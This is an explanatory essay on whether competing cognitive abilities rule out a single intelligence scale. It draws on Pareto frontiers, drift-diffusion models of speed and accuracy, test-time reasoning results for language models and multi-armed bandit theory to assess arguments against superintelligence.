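# Tradeoffs between cognitive abilities and whether intelligence can be measured on one scale

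## The argument that abilities compete, and what would make it succeed

Intelligence usually means whatever minds draw on when they learn, reason, remember and solve problems. People often speak of it as one quantity, of which a mouse has a little, a person has more and a future machine may have more still. Such a quantity could be measured on a single scale, which gives each mind one number and ranks all minds from less to more intelligent. The alternative is a profile, which lists a mind's scores on several abilities, where an ability is how well the mind does on a defined class of tasks. Nobody doubts that minds have profiles, but people disagree about whether abilities compete, so that past some point a mind gets better at one thing only by getting worse at another (a tradeoff). They also disagree about what this would imply for superintelligence, a hypothetical mind far more intelligent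 than any human.

Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, argued in 2017 that "smarter than humans" means nothing because "intelligence is not a single dimension." His essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, which appears on his blog The Technium, criticizes a chart in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* that runs in a straight line from small animals up to geniuses and beyond. Kelly observed that no scientific measure puts a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel, an octopus and a gorilla in order of intelligence. A squirrel remembers where it left several thousand acorns, and a calculator beats everyone at arithmetic. He also cited a maxim from engineering: "You cannot optimize every dimension. You can only have tradeoffs." A mind built to do everything, he argued, would be like a Swiss army knife, passable at many jobs and excellent at none. He expected machines to exceed people along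 many dimensions, but wrote that "no one entity will do all we do better."

Kelly ended the essay by conceding that he could be wrong and that a universal metric might be found. His view has changed little since. In *The Periodic Table of Cognition*, from September 2025, he describes intelligence as a compound of dozens or perhaps hundreds of elements, such as long-term memory and spatial awareness. He expects engineers to mix these in different strengths to make thousands of types of mind.

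The neuroscientist Erik Hoel tried to give Kelly's argument a foundation in a July 2017 essay, now on his site The Intrinsic Perspective. He started with the no free lunch theorems, mathematical results showing that an algorithm that does better on one class of problems does worse on another. Hoel recognized that the theorems cover every possible problem, however unlikely, so he did not rely on them. He instead proposed a looser "No Free Lunch principle" for evolution, learning and engineering, which holds that adapting a brain or a network to one problem makes it worse at others. His main support is an analogy with a superorganism that is fitter in every environment than the fittest creature now living there. It would have to tolerate more heat than the bacteria of deep-sea vents, be hardier than a tardigrade (a microscopic animal famous for surviving extreme conditions), and hunt better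 than a pack of orcas. Hoel says such a creature can be defined but not built, and he thinks the same is true of a mind that plays perfect Go, bluffs at poker, tells a funny story and factors enormous numbers.

In a later note at the end of the essay, Hoel concedes that single agents now do very well across many tasks without switching between modules as he had described, and says he expects to see human-equivalent "general" AI in his lifetime. He keeps the principle, though, along with his conclusion that true superintelligence is impossible. In February 2023 he wrote in *I am Bing, and I am evil* that artificial general intelligence had arrived in a very early form and that it threatened humanity, although he was still not fully confident in the thought experiments about superintelligence.

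Drawn together from Kelly and Hoel, the argument has four steps:

1. Intelligence consists of several abilities.
2. The abilities compete: past some point, a mind can improve at one only by getting worse at another.
3. So no mind can be the best at everything, because some specialist will beat it at the specialist's own task.
4. So no mind can be more intelligent than humans across the board, and no single scale orders all minds.

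The argument goes wrong between its last two steps. A mind that is the best at everything must beat every other mind at what that other mind does best, while a mind that is better than humans at everything need only beat humans. Hoel's superorganism has to outdo the orca, the tardigrade and the bacterium together, which is much harder than outdoing any one of them.

*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, makes the point with baseball. Running, throwing, judging pitches and hitting are different skills, and playing center field takes all of them. Yet every major league center fielder is vastly better at the job than the post's author, because the professional is better at each skill. Similarly, "smarter than humans" could have a clear meaning however many dimensions intelligence has.

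*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, by a blogger whom readers address as Kaura, also responds to the superorganism argument. Kaura suggests that human civilisation already comes fairly close to being a superorganism, since people can rid a square kilometre of tardigrades if they want to, and tardigrades cannot do the same to people. This is a good answer to the claim that specialists always win, but it concerns controlling an environment rather than surviving in it, and it relies on a whole civilisation with its tools, whereas Hoel was asking about one organism.

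### Dominance, frontier and budget

The center fielder's advantage is called Pareto dominance. Mind A dominates mind B if A is at least as good on every ability and better on at least one. *Post Hoc Extraction of Pareto Fronts for Continuous Control* (2026), a paper on machine learning for control tasks, defines dominance the same way for systems that pursue several goals at once. If each of two minds is better than the other at something, neither dominates, and the two are incomparable.

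Any such comparison has to account for each mind's budget, which is its stock of computing power, memory, time, energy and data. Kelly himself insists on this. He points out that all computers are equivalent given infinite memory and time, and that no real computer has either. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, build a newer version of the argument on the same premise in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They argue that if a system spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks, each task's share approaches zero, so a system that concentrates on a finite set of tasks will do better on that set.

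For a given budget, the frontier is the set of ability profiles in which no mind can improve one ability without losing some of another. It can be found by elimination, as *Pareto optimality, economy–effectiveness trade-offs and ion channel degeneracy* explains for nerve cells. If neurons are compared on how well they compute and how little energy they use, the frontier is what remains after removing every neuron that another beats on both. No arrangement of the cell's ion channels can achieve a combination of performance and energy use beyond that frontier.

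Biology supports Hoel here. Sheftel, Shoval and colleagues (2013), in *The geometry of the Pareto front in biological phenotype space*, start from the observation that no single set of bodily traits, or phenotype, can be optimal for all of an organism's tasks. Earlier work had assumed that performance at a task falls off with distance from the ideal body for it. On that assumption, the best compromises form simple shapes, such as line segments and triangles, with a specialist at each corner. Sheftel and colleagues relax the assumption and find that the shapes mostly remain, but with gently curved edges. So a versatile creature on the frontier does perform worse at each task than a specialist in that task. The comparison of humans with machines, however, depends on a separate question, which is how far one creature's frontier lies from another's.

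A toy case makes this plain. Let there be two abilities, x and y, and let one unit of budget buy one point of either. A mind with budget R can reach any profile whose scores add up to R or less, and its frontier is the line x + y = R. Take three minds, each on its own frontier:

| Mind | Budget R | x | y | Average, equal weights | Average, 90% weight on x |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large generalist | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
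| Small all-rounder | 10 | 7 | 3 | 5 | 6.6 |
| Specialist | 12 | 12 | 0 | 6 | 10.8 |

Each of these minds can gain a point of x only by losing a point of y. The generalist still dominates the all-rounder, by 10 to 7 on one ability and 10 to 3 on the other. The tradeoff within each mind doesn't prevent this, because the two minds are on different frontiers. The generalist therefore comes out ahead under any positive weights on x and y.

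The specialist has little more than half the generalist's budget, yet it beats the generalist at x, 12 to 10, and loses only at y. As the last two columns show, which of the two counts as more intelligent depends on how x and y are weighted, and the profiles don't determine which weights to use. Kelly is right about cases like this one. A squirrel that remembers where its acorns are may not be comparable in intelligence with a mind that has far greater resources.

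But the specialist escapes being dominated only because of how the generalist divided its 20 units. The generalist could have chosen (12,8), which dominates (12,0). In this model, a mind with a larger budget can always choose a point that dominates any one rival with a smaller budget. Dominating many specialists from a single point takes more. To dominate both (12,0) and (0,12), a mind must be at (12,12), which takes a budget of 24. With n abilities and a 12-point specialist in each, it takes 12n. Goldfeder and colleagues get their impossibility result by letting n go to infinity while the budget stays fixed. If the list of tasks is finite, a mind with a large enough budget can dominate every specialist.

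Two minds can also be incomparable when there is no tradeoff between abilities. Suppose abilities x and y draw on nothing in common and each can rise to 10. A mind that has mostly practised x scores (8,2), and one that has mostly practised y scores (3,6). Neither dominates, yet either could raise its weaker score without lowering its stronger one.

Much of the evidence that Kelly and Hoel offer is of this kind. The squirrel's memory for acorns comes with weaknesses elsewhere, but Kelly does not show that the memory causes them. Hoel cites research by Julian Togelius in which no game-playing program did well across a whole selection of computer games. What made each program good at some games may have made it bad at others, or the programs may just have been weak, and we can't tell from the scores which is true. To show a tradeoff, one has to hold total resources fixed, improve one ability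 and find that another gets worse.

Present-day AI systems pose the same difficulty. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes their capabilities as profoundly uneven. In one of her examples, researchers took an arithmetic problem about picking kiwis and added the irrelevant remark that five of the kiwis were smaller than average. In 2025 a team at Apple found that every model it tested did substantially worse on problems altered in this way. Ignoring such remarks does not seem to require a model to give up any other ability.

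Kelly has a good reply to the argument from dominance, which is that dominance holds only relative to a list of abilities. A reader of the Princeton CITP post asked whether we know the component skills of intelligence as we know those of center field. If we add a third ability, at which the small all-rounder scores 1 and the large generalist 0, the generalist no longer dominates. Kelly expects a very long list, much of it still undiscovered, and dominance becomes rarer as the list grows. Kaura would limit the list to the skills that help a mind predict and influence the actual world, but admits that we do not know very well which skills those are. That restriction seems right if the worry is about machines outmatching people, but someone interested in minds in general could reasonably reject it. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel might also reject it; their *Artificial Intelligence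 as Strange Intelligence* criticises the whole linear ordering from "subhuman" to "superintelligent".

### Three questions about any conflict

If someone identifies two abilities that do seem to conflict, how much this helps Kelly and Hoel depends on whether one mind can choose its point on the frontier separately for each task, whether the frontier moves outward when the budget grows, and whether the conflict remains at every finite budget.

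An animal mostly can't change its body, but a mind that could redistribute its 20 units before every task would score 20 on x when a task needed x, and 20 on y when the next one needed y. As long as tasks came one at a time, its profile would in effect be (20,20), and the tradeoff would limit it only when a task needed both. Kaura expects artificial minds to work somewhat like this, turning modules on and off to suit the problem, which people can do only clumsily.

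There is some evidence that one system can cover a frontier. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) reports on a single AI model trained for several objectives, which users can rebalance through the prompt. The model reached a frontier comparable to the one researchers get by training a separate model for each balance. These objectives concerned the model's behaviour and are not quite abilities, but the structure is the same. Goldfeder and colleagues also allow for this possibility. They write that an AI that folds both proteins and laundry will not match the protein specialist unless it "internally recovers specialization", for instance by routing each job to a dedicated submodel. That is a large exception, since a mind with specialists inside it is still one mind, though the submodels take up memory and need training.

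In the toy case, the frontier moves outward with every unit of budget. Suppose instead that x + y could never exceed 10 for any mind, whatever its budget. Then no mind could ever dominate the small all-rounder at (7,3). The argument from tradeoffs would succeed against superintelligence in this situation, which requires that resources do not shift the frontier and that humans are already on it. For the second condition, Kelly offers mainly a question ("Why can't we be at the maximum?"), and Kaura notes the absence of positive evidence. A commenter on Hoel's essay compared the case with speed, where the speed of light limits every machine but machines can still be very fast by human standards.

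The question about finite budgets distinguishes tradeoffs that belong to the task from those that belong to a particular brain or design. On the line x + y = R, the conflict is intrinsic to the task and remains at every finite R. Even a mind with a million units must reduce y to increase x. But if each ability has a maximum of 10, because the tasks have perfect answers, a mind with 20 units can reach (10,10), and the conflict disappears. Hoel's principle, if true, would mean that lasting conflicts are everywhere, so that no mind that can be built performs every function perfectly. Kaura grants this. But a mind at (500,500) on the line x + y = 1,000 dominates everything in the table, even though it is imperfect at both abilities and cannot improve at either without getting worse at the other.

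## Speed against accuracy in people and machines

People and other animals tend to make worse decisions when they hurry. Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, cites examples from house-hunting ants, bumblebees and monkeys. The evidence for choices goes back to 1911, when the psychologist Henmon asked people which of two lines was longer, sorted the answers by how long each had taken, and found an orderly relation between time and accuracy. So speed and accuracy conflict within a single mind. Psychologists also have a mathematical model of this conflict, which lets us calculate what causes it and what would reduce it.

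### Evidence and thresholds

In a standard laboratory task, a person watches a cloud of moving dots. Some drift together to the left or right while the rest move at random, and the viewer has to say which way the group is going. A single glimpse is unreliable, so watching for longer helps. The drift-diffusion model describes the decision as a running total of evidence that starts at zero, rises with evidence for "right" and falls with evidence for "left". If the correct answer is "right", the total rises at an average rate v, called the drift rate, but random noise makes it fluctuate. The viewer answers "right" if the total reaches a threshold at +a first, or "left" if it reaches −a first. Errors happen when noise carries the total to the wrong threshold.

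Bogacz, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, give formulas for how often this happens and how long a decision takes. With the noise set to one unit, they are:

error rate = 1 / (1 + exp(2va))

mean decision time = (a / v) × tanh(va)

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as va grows, so a careful decision takes about a/v units of time. A few values show how the two quantities behave:

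| Drift rate v | Threshold a | Errors | Mean decision time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 11.9% | 0.76 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8% | 1.93 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.25% | 2.99 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.8% | 0.48 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.03% | 1.00 |

With v at 1, raising the threshold from 1 to 2 cuts errors from 11.9% to 1.8% but makes the decision take two and a half times as long. Each further unit of threshold divides the odds of an error by about seven, so errors become very rare but never reach zero. This kind of caution moves a mind along its frontier, while better evidence, meaning a higher drift rate, moves the frontier itself. A mind with v = 2 and a = 1 errs 1.8% of the time and takes 0.48 units of time to decide, so it is both more accurate and faster than the mind in the top row.

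A given error rate fixes the product va, so the decision time at that error rate is proportional to 1/v². Doubling the drift rate v therefore cuts the decision time to a quarter at the same accuracy, and raising it tenfold cuts the time to a hundredth. One way to raise v is to add sensors. If four sensors pick up the same signal with independent noise, averaging their readings halves the noise, which has the same effect as doubling v.

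Some evidence suggests that brains work roughly like this. Bogacz and colleagues describe recordings from monkeys doing the dots task, in which certain neurons fire faster and faster as the dots move. The moment their firing rate reaches a fixed level predicts when the monkey responds.

A cleverer procedure cannot escape the conflict between speed and accuracy without better evidence, as Abraham Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948. They showed that the sequential probability ratio test, which Wald and George Barnard had developed independently a few years earlier, needs the fewest observations on average of any procedure with the same error rates. After each observation, the test compares how probable all the observations so far would be under each of two hypotheses. It stops when the ratio of the two probabilities passes an upper or a lower limit. The drift-diffusion model is the same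 test with evidence that arrives continuously, so no mind can achieve a better tradeoff between speed and accuracy than the model does with evidence of the same quality.

A task for rats illustrates the theorem. In *Regulation of the decision threshold by the locus coeruleus*, 32 rats watched lights flash on their left and right. Three quarters of the flashes came from the side with the reward, and a rat could choose a side at any time. If we assume that the flashes are independent, a perfect observer who chose after the first flash would be right 75% of the time. Waiting until one side led by two flashes would raise this to 90% and take 3.2 flashes on average, and waiting for a lead of three would raise it to 96% and take 5.6. No brain or computer that sees only these flashes can reach 90% with fewer flashes on average.

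This is a real example of a frontier that more resources cannot shift, because the observer cannot make the evidence arrive faster. Even a superintelligence would have to wait for the flashes. It could still beat the rats, which averaged 75.8% correct over more than 514,000 trials, about what a perfect observer would get from a single flash. Most of the rats did better when they waited longer. The limit applies only if the flashes are the only evidence. A mind that noticed another clue to the reward's location, such as its smell, would have better evidence and a new frontier.

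Many minds don't reach the frontier that their evidence allows. Suppose a viewer with v = 1 always answers after 0.76 units of time, however clear the evidence is. This viewer errs 19.1% of the time, compared with 11.9% for one who waits for the threshold and takes the same time on average. Answering at a fixed time wastes time on clear cases and cuts unclear ones short. Bogacz and colleagues compared six models of simple choice and found that five can be reduced to the drift-diffusion model, at least in some limit. The exception, a race model in which evidence for each option accumulates separately, is not optimal. A mind that decides inefficiently can become both faster and more accurate by changing its procedure.

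### Deadlines, payoffs and instructions

Psychologists usually ask people to be both fast and accurate. Ward Edwards, quoted by Heitz, joked that a computing machine "would reject as insoluble" a problem with such instructions. To measure the tradeoff, experimenters have to push people towards speed or accuracy. In what Heitz considers the first true experiment of this type, Howell and Kreidler told some groups to favour speed, some accuracy and others both. Verbal instructions are imprecise, however. Two people told to hurry may do so to different degrees, and Heitz thinks that people struggle to keep more than three levels of urgency apart.

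Paul Fitts used points instead. In both conditions, a fast, correct answer earned one point and a slow, wrong answer lost one. In the speed condition, a correct but slow answer lost half a point, while a wrong but fast one lost only a tenth. In the accuracy condition, Fitts swapped these two penalties. The points shifted both response times and accuracy, even when nobody told the participants what to favour.

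An experiment by Heitz and Randall Engle shows why one measurement is rarely enough. They compared people with high and low working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it. Participants had to name the middle letter in a row such as HHHHH or HHSHH, with deadlines ranging from 200 to 700 milliseconds. On rows with conflicting letters, both groups were near chance when they answered very fast, and both seemed to reach the same accuracy when they had enough time. In between, the high-memory group's accuracy rose faster with time, so that group had the better tradeoff between speed and accuracy. An experimenter who only gave participants plenty of time would have concluded that the groups were equal at the task.

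People can shift between speed and accuracy from one task to the next fairly easily when told which to favor. Heitz lists instructions and deadlines among the methods that take effect quickly. Some experimenters change the instruction on every trial. *The impact of MRI scanner environment on perceptual decision-making* describes a dots experiment by Forstmann and colleagues in which nineteen participants were cued before each trial to stress speed, accuracy or both equally.

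People adjust less readily when they have to work out the best balance for themselves. A long pause after each answer leaves fewer chances to earn a reward, so people do better by being careful with each one. If the next question comes at once, they do better by answering faster and accepting more errors. Heitz reports that even the most sensitive participants may need as many as 20 trials to settle after the pause changes, and some never respond to the change.

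Hurrying may do more than lower the threshold. *The samplr package*, a 2026 paper on software for modelling human judgment, cites an analysis that attributes the tradeoff mainly to changes in the threshold, but partly to changes in drift rate and in the time people take to see the stimulus and press the key. A person under time pressure may therefore trade accuracy for speed and also fall below the best accuracy possible at that speed.

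### Drift rate and intelligence

Anyone can become faster by being less careful, so, as *Quantifying the benefits of using decision models* points out, neither speed nor accuracy alone measures ability. Drift rate is a better measure. If two people have the same drift rate but different thresholds, one may be faster and the other more accurate. But a person with a higher drift rate can always find a threshold that makes them both faster and more accurate than any given person with a lower one. On a single task of this kind, one number can therefore rank minds by ability, even though each of them has to trade speed against accuracy.

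*Diffusion Modeling and Intelligence* (Lerche, von Krause and colleagues, 2020) reviews earlier studies of whether a person's drift rate is consistent across tasks and whether it is related to intelligence. In the study that found the closest link, Schmiedek and colleagues (2007) gave people eight quick tasks involving words, numbers and spatial judgments. The drift rate common to these tasks correlated at 0.79 with reasoning ability and at 0.59 with psychometric speed, which is how quickly people get through easy test items. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one.) People who reasoned better also tended to have lower thresholds (a correlation of −0.48), so they were if anything less cautious on these quick tasks.

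The correlation of 0.79 is between factors that a statistical model estimates from many scores, a method that removes much of the measurement error. Studies that used drift rates from single tasks found weaker correlations. Ratcliff and colleagues reported correlations with IQ of 0.53 for recognizing real words, 0.55 for recognizing items seen earlier and 0.24 for judging numbers of objects. Schmitz and Wilhelm found a correlation of 0.29 for comparing figures and no reliable correlation for visual search.

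Lerche and colleagues then ran a broader test with 125 people and 18 tasks. Half of the tasks took well under a second per answer, and the other half took about three seconds. A general drift-rate factor correlated at 0.45 with general intelligence, which is what scores on different mental tests have in common. A second factor, specific to the slower tasks, correlated with it at 0.68, and together the two factors accounted for about two thirds of the differences in general intelligence. But the general factor accounted for only 20% of the variation in drift rates, while 63% was error or specific to single tasks. Drift rates for numbers and for words were also related to the matching parts of the intelligence test. A single number therefore summarizes a person's drift rates across tasks only roughly.

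Later studies have found the same kind of overlap. In *The common factor of executive functions* (2024), Löffler and colleagues measured drift rates on tasks meant to test separate forms of mental control and found that one factor described the results almost as well as three. *A comprehensive psychometrics of cognitive ability measures* (2026) extracted a drift-rate factor from five tasks that correlated with every other ability factor in the study.

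Weigard, Molloy and colleagues (2026), in *The diffusion model's drift rate parameter primarily reflects efficiency, rather than speed*, give good reasons to doubt that intelligent people have faster brains. Someone can take in information quickly and still have a low drift rate if much of that information is irrelevant. To separate speed from efficiency, they used a race model, which keeps separate running totals of evidence for the right and wrong answers. The average rate at which the totals grow measures raw speed, and the difference between the rates measures how well a person picks out relevant evidence.

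They fitted the model to data from about 1,000 young adults, more than 9,000 children and 226 people tested online. Drift rate correlated at between 0.59 and 0.89 with the ability to pick out relevant evidence, but only at between 0.14 and 0.35 with raw speed. In a task where adults and children judged whether a picture matched the one shown two pictures earlier, efficiency accounted for about 20% of the variation in a broad score of cognitive ability, while raw speed accounted for less than 1%. These results suggest that the people with high scores are mostly those who get better evidence out of the same stimulus, and so can be both quick and accurate. That conclusion depends on the race model being a fair description of how people decide, though the model did fit the data well on every task.

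In *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing*, Schirner, Deco and Ritter (2023) analysed results from 1,176 people who took a test of 24 pattern puzzles, arranged from easy to hard, with no time limit. People with higher intelligence scores reached correct answers faster than others on the first eight puzzles but more slowly on the remaining sixteen. The test stops after five wrong answers in a row, so high scorers got to harder puzzles. Comparing people on each puzzle separately rules this out as the reason they were slower.

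This fits the threshold account fairly well. On an easy puzzle, good evidence comes quickly and more time adds little, while on a hard one it is worth waiting. High scorers seem to adjust their speed to the difficulty. However, the comparison covers only correct answers, and some of the low scorers' quick ones may have been lucky guesses. The study also does not show that high scorers would do worse than low scorers if both had the same short time to solve the hard puzzles, as they would if they were really sacrificing speed.

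To look for a cause in the brain, Schirner and colleagues also built computer models of 650 participants' brains. In these models, stronger synchrony between regions made the simulated decision circuits gather evidence for longer and make fewer mistakes. If wiring sets a person's balance between speed and accuracy, the tradeoff could be partly fixed in each brain. The human data support this only weakly, since the average strength of connections between regions correlated at just 0.13 with the time people took over correct answers, and hardly at all with general intelligence.

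### Thinking time in machines

Machines can also take longer over a question to get a better answer. Researchers use the term "test-time compute" for the computation a trained model uses to answer a question. The simplest way to use more of it is to have the model try the same question several times and take the majority answer. If a model is right on 60% of attempts at a yes-or-no question, and its mistakes are independent, the majority of eleven attempts is right about 75% of the time, but this takes eleven times the computation. Game-playing programs use test-time compute to look further ahead. Reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer, use it to produce more intermediate steps. The length of these steps is usually measured in tokens, which are words or fragments of words.

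*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) starts from the finding that more reasoning generally helps models, but studies the exceptions. Its methods also show how much control users had over the balance between speed and accuracy in the models of 2025. OpenAI's reasoning models offered low, medium and high settings. For Claude models, the researchers could turn extended reasoning off or set a budget, such as 1,024 or 4,096 tokens. The models followed these requests only loosely, but the same model could still answer one question quickly and the next slowly, much as people can speed up when an experimenter tells them to hurry.

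More training is another way to reach the same accuracy. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Jones studied programs that learned the board game Hex with AlphaZero, a method in which a program improves by playing against itself. As *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) summarizes the results, a program's rating rose with the logarithm of training computation, so each tenfold increase added about the same number of rating points, whatever the size of the board. Jones also found a simple relationship by which computation during training could replace computation during play. This was surprising because choosing a move had seemed to need much less computation than training. Jones explained that computation during play has to improve the choice in only one position, while training has to improve choices across all the positions that may come up.

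Extra training therefore does for a machine roughly what a higher drift rate does for a person, reducing the deliberation needed to give an answer of the same quality. A developer pays for training once and benefits on every later question, but pays for long reasoning each time it is used. More training and shorter reasoning make sense for a model that answers millions of similar questions, while long reasoning may be the better choice for a single very hard problem.

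How long a user waits also depends on the hardware and on how much of the computation can run in parallel, not only on the total amount. Eleven independent attempts can run side by side and finish in about the time of one. A chain of reasoning is harder to speed up this way because each step depends on the ones before it. A faster chip still shortens the wait, at least until limits such as signal delay in very large computers matter. A machine with more hardware can therefore be both faster and more accurate than one with less.

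### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

All of this assumes that further thought improves the answer. Gema and colleagues looked for tasks on which it makes the answer worse. In one set of questions, the model reads that someone has an apple and an orange, followed by irrelevant statements about probabilities, and must say how many fruits there are. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% when there were five distracting statements and the model chose how long to reason. OpenAI's o3 was steadier, and when the distractions were computer code, it improved with a larger reasoning budget.

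The models' written reasoning suggests that they tried to use every piece of information in the question, so longer reasoning gave irrelevant details more chances to influence the answer. Familiar wording also misled them. Gema and colleagues wrote trivial questions that looked like famous puzzles. In one, they gave the odds of a shared birthday among the people "in a room", then asked how many rooms there were. Models often recognized the puzzle and applied its complicated solution. Adding distractions to these questions tended to raise accuracy, most clearly for o3, apparently because the famous puzzle became harder to recognize.

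In a more realistic task, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. Study hours were by far the best predictor, correlating at 0.73 with actual grades. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions relied less on study hours and more on plausible but weaker predictors such as sleep and stress. Giving the model a few examples of students with their actual grades largely corrected this without any cut in reasoning time, so the problem lay in the evidence the model had to work from.

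The drift-diffusion model has a counterpart to these failures. If misleading material makes the evidence favor the wrong answer on balance, the drift rate is negative and extra caution leads to more errors. With a drift rate of −0.5, raising the threshold from 1 to 2 increases errors from 73% to 88%.

Some of the other results are harder to interpret. Gema and colleagues also tested models on logic puzzles that require combining many clues to work out, say, which position the designer occupies. They let the models choose how long to reason, sampled five answers to each puzzle and ranked them by length. The longer answers were less accurate for all three models they examined closely. But a model may write more because its reasoning has already gone wrong, in which case the extra length didn't cause the error. The same thing happens in people. Bogacz and colleagues explain that when drift rate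 varies from trial to trial, errors take longer on average than correct answers because most errors come from trials with poor evidence, so making people answer those trials sooner would not make them more accurate.

When Gema and colleagues set the reasoning budget themselves, the results on the puzzles were more mixed. Claude Opus 4 first improved, then got worse and then recovered, o3 showed no clear pattern on most puzzle sizes, and only DeepSeek R1 got worse throughout. There is better evidence that longer reasoning itself reduces accuracy on the counting questions, where Claude Opus 4 also declined under imposed budgets. The effect is still far from general. On standard arithmetic tests, including one that contains irrelevant information, the models stayed accurate however long they reasoned, and Gema and colleagues had to build new tasks to show the decline.

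These failures are evidence against the idea that more computation always means more ability, but they do not show that abilities compete. Where a short answer is both quicker and more accurate than a long one, there is no tradeoff. The model is inside its frontier, and being able to reason for longer does it no harm if it can tell when to stop. The sequential probability ratio test has such a stopping rule built in, while a language model has to learn one, and training can help. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) reports on models that reason about audio, whose accuracy had collapsed or fluctuated as they reasoned for longer. Rewarding the quality of the reasoning process allowed accuracy to climb to 76.5% with longer reasoning. Adding a penalty for needless length raised it to 77.1% and cut the reasoning to about 35 to 40 tokens.

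## Exploring new options against exploiting known ones

A person watching moving dots gives up only time to get better evidence. Often, getting evidence also means giving up reward, because the only way to learn about an option is to choose it. A doctor with two treatments of unknown value can find out which works better only by giving some patients the worse one. Researchers use "exploration" to mean choosing an option in order to learn about it, and "exploitation" to mean choosing the option that has worked best so far.

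The standard mathematical version of this problem is the multi-armed bandit. Lai and Robbins explain in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules* (1985) that the name comes from an imagined slot machine with several arms. Each arm pays random rewards around an average the player doesn't know. In every round the player pulls one arm and sees only what that arm pays. The player's regret is the reward lost, on average, compared with pulling the best arm every time.

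### The price of finding out

Suppose there are two options, one of which pays 0.2 more on average, and that single payments vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 1. A player with 1,000 rounds tries each option m times and then stays with whichever has paid more. Each of the m trials of the worse option costs 0.2. After the trials, 1,000 − 2m rounds remain, and the player loses 0.2 in each of them if the worse option happened to look better. Writing Φ for the normal distribution function, the chance of that is Φ(−0.2√(m/2)), so:

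expected regret = 0.2m + 0.2(1000 − 2m) × Φ(−0.2√(m/2))

| Trials of each option (m) | Chance of settling on the worse option | Regret over 1,000 rounds | Regret over 100,000 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 33% | 66 | 6,548 |
| 100 | 7.9% | 33 | 1,590 |
| 300 | 0.7% | 61 | 202 |
| 500 | 0.08% | 100 | 115 |

With 1,000 rounds, a player earns the most by trying each option about 100 times. A player who tries each 300 times is much surer which is better but earns less, and one who tries each 500 times is almost certain but has no rounds left to use that knowledge. Past 100 trials of each, learning and earning conflict. *Achieving the Pareto Frontier of Regret Minimization and Best Arm Identification* (2021) studies this conflict more generally and gives an algorithm that comes close to the best possible tradeoffs when each option's average reward stays fixed. If an adversary can set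 the rewards, no algorithm can be optimal at both learning and earning.

Exploration lowers the average reward less in a longer game. If the player tries each option 500 times in a game of 100,000 rounds, total regret is only three and a half times the lowest total in the short game, although the game is a hundred times as long. The loss per round falls from 0.033 to about 0.001.

A cleverer player would not fix the number of trials in advance. Lai and Robbins designed rules that give each option an upper confidence bound, an optimistic estimate of its average that is furthest above the observed average when the player has tried the option only a few times. The player stays with the current leader unless another option's bound is at least as high as the leader's average. Later algorithms, known as UCB, pick the option with the highest bound.

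Lai and Robbins also proved a limit on how well any such rule can do. For two options with noise of 1 and a gap of Δ, regret over n rounds must eventually grow at least as fast as (2/Δ) × ln n. With a gap of 0.2, this is 10 × ln n, so making a long enough game ten times longer adds at least about 23 points of regret. The theorem describes long-run growth and sets no minimum for a game of a particular length, so a player can lose only 33 points in 1,000 rounds.

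No learner can do better, because a good option can have a run of bad luck. A player who has nearly given up on option B could have seen the same results if B were the better option but its first rewards were low. The chance of such a run shrinks exponentially with the number of times the player has tried B, but the reward lost to it grows with the number of rounds left, because the player would keep choosing the wrong option. To keep the expected loss low, the player has to try B a number of times that grows with the logarithm of n, and if B is worse, each of those trials loses reward.

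### Doing well in one world at the expense of another

The theorem applies only to rules that do reasonably well whichever option is best. A player who always chooses option A has no regret if A is best, but loses something in every round if it isn't. Lattimore (2015), in *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits*, studied the strategies between this one and treating the options alike. For each option, he considered the largest regret a player could suffer if that option were best. He found that with two options and n rounds, the product of these two regrets must be at least about n.

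In a game of 10,000 rounds, a player can limit regret to about 100 whether A or B is best. Reducing it to 10 when A is best raises it to about 1,000 when B is best. (These numbers ignore constant factors, which Lattimore's theorem leaves fairly loose.) With K options and n rounds, a worst-case regret of R on one option forces a regret of order nK/R on some other. Lattimore suggests that a company might accept this tradeoff if it wanted to lose very little should its existing strategy turn out to be nearly optimal.

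There is an intrinsic tradeoff between the ability to do well in worlds where A is best and the ability to do well in worlds where B is best. More computing power can't remove it, because the theorem covers every possible rule for choosing. So a superintelligence that starts with no information about the options cannot dominate the player who always chooses A. Kelly and Hoel are right that some specialist will win here, but this one wins only because its fixed choice happens to be the best option. The superintelligence would still do far better across both kinds of world, and any advance evidence about which option is better would change the problem.

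### How people explore

Exploration is more useful when there is time to use what one learns. *Humans use directed and random exploration to solve the explore-exploit dilemma* (Wilson and colleagues, 2014) tested whether people explore more when they have more choices left. Students chose between two slot machines that gave between 1 and 100 points. The experimenters dictated the first four plays of each game, and in some games the student saw one machine three times and the other once. The student then made either one or six free choices.

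When students had six choices left, they picked the less familiar machine about half the time even if it had paid 8 points less on average. Of the 30 people in the analysis, 25 valued information more in the longer games, and 28 chose more randomly in them. People can therefore change how much they explore or exploit from one game to the next, much as they can switch between favoring speed and favoring accuracy.

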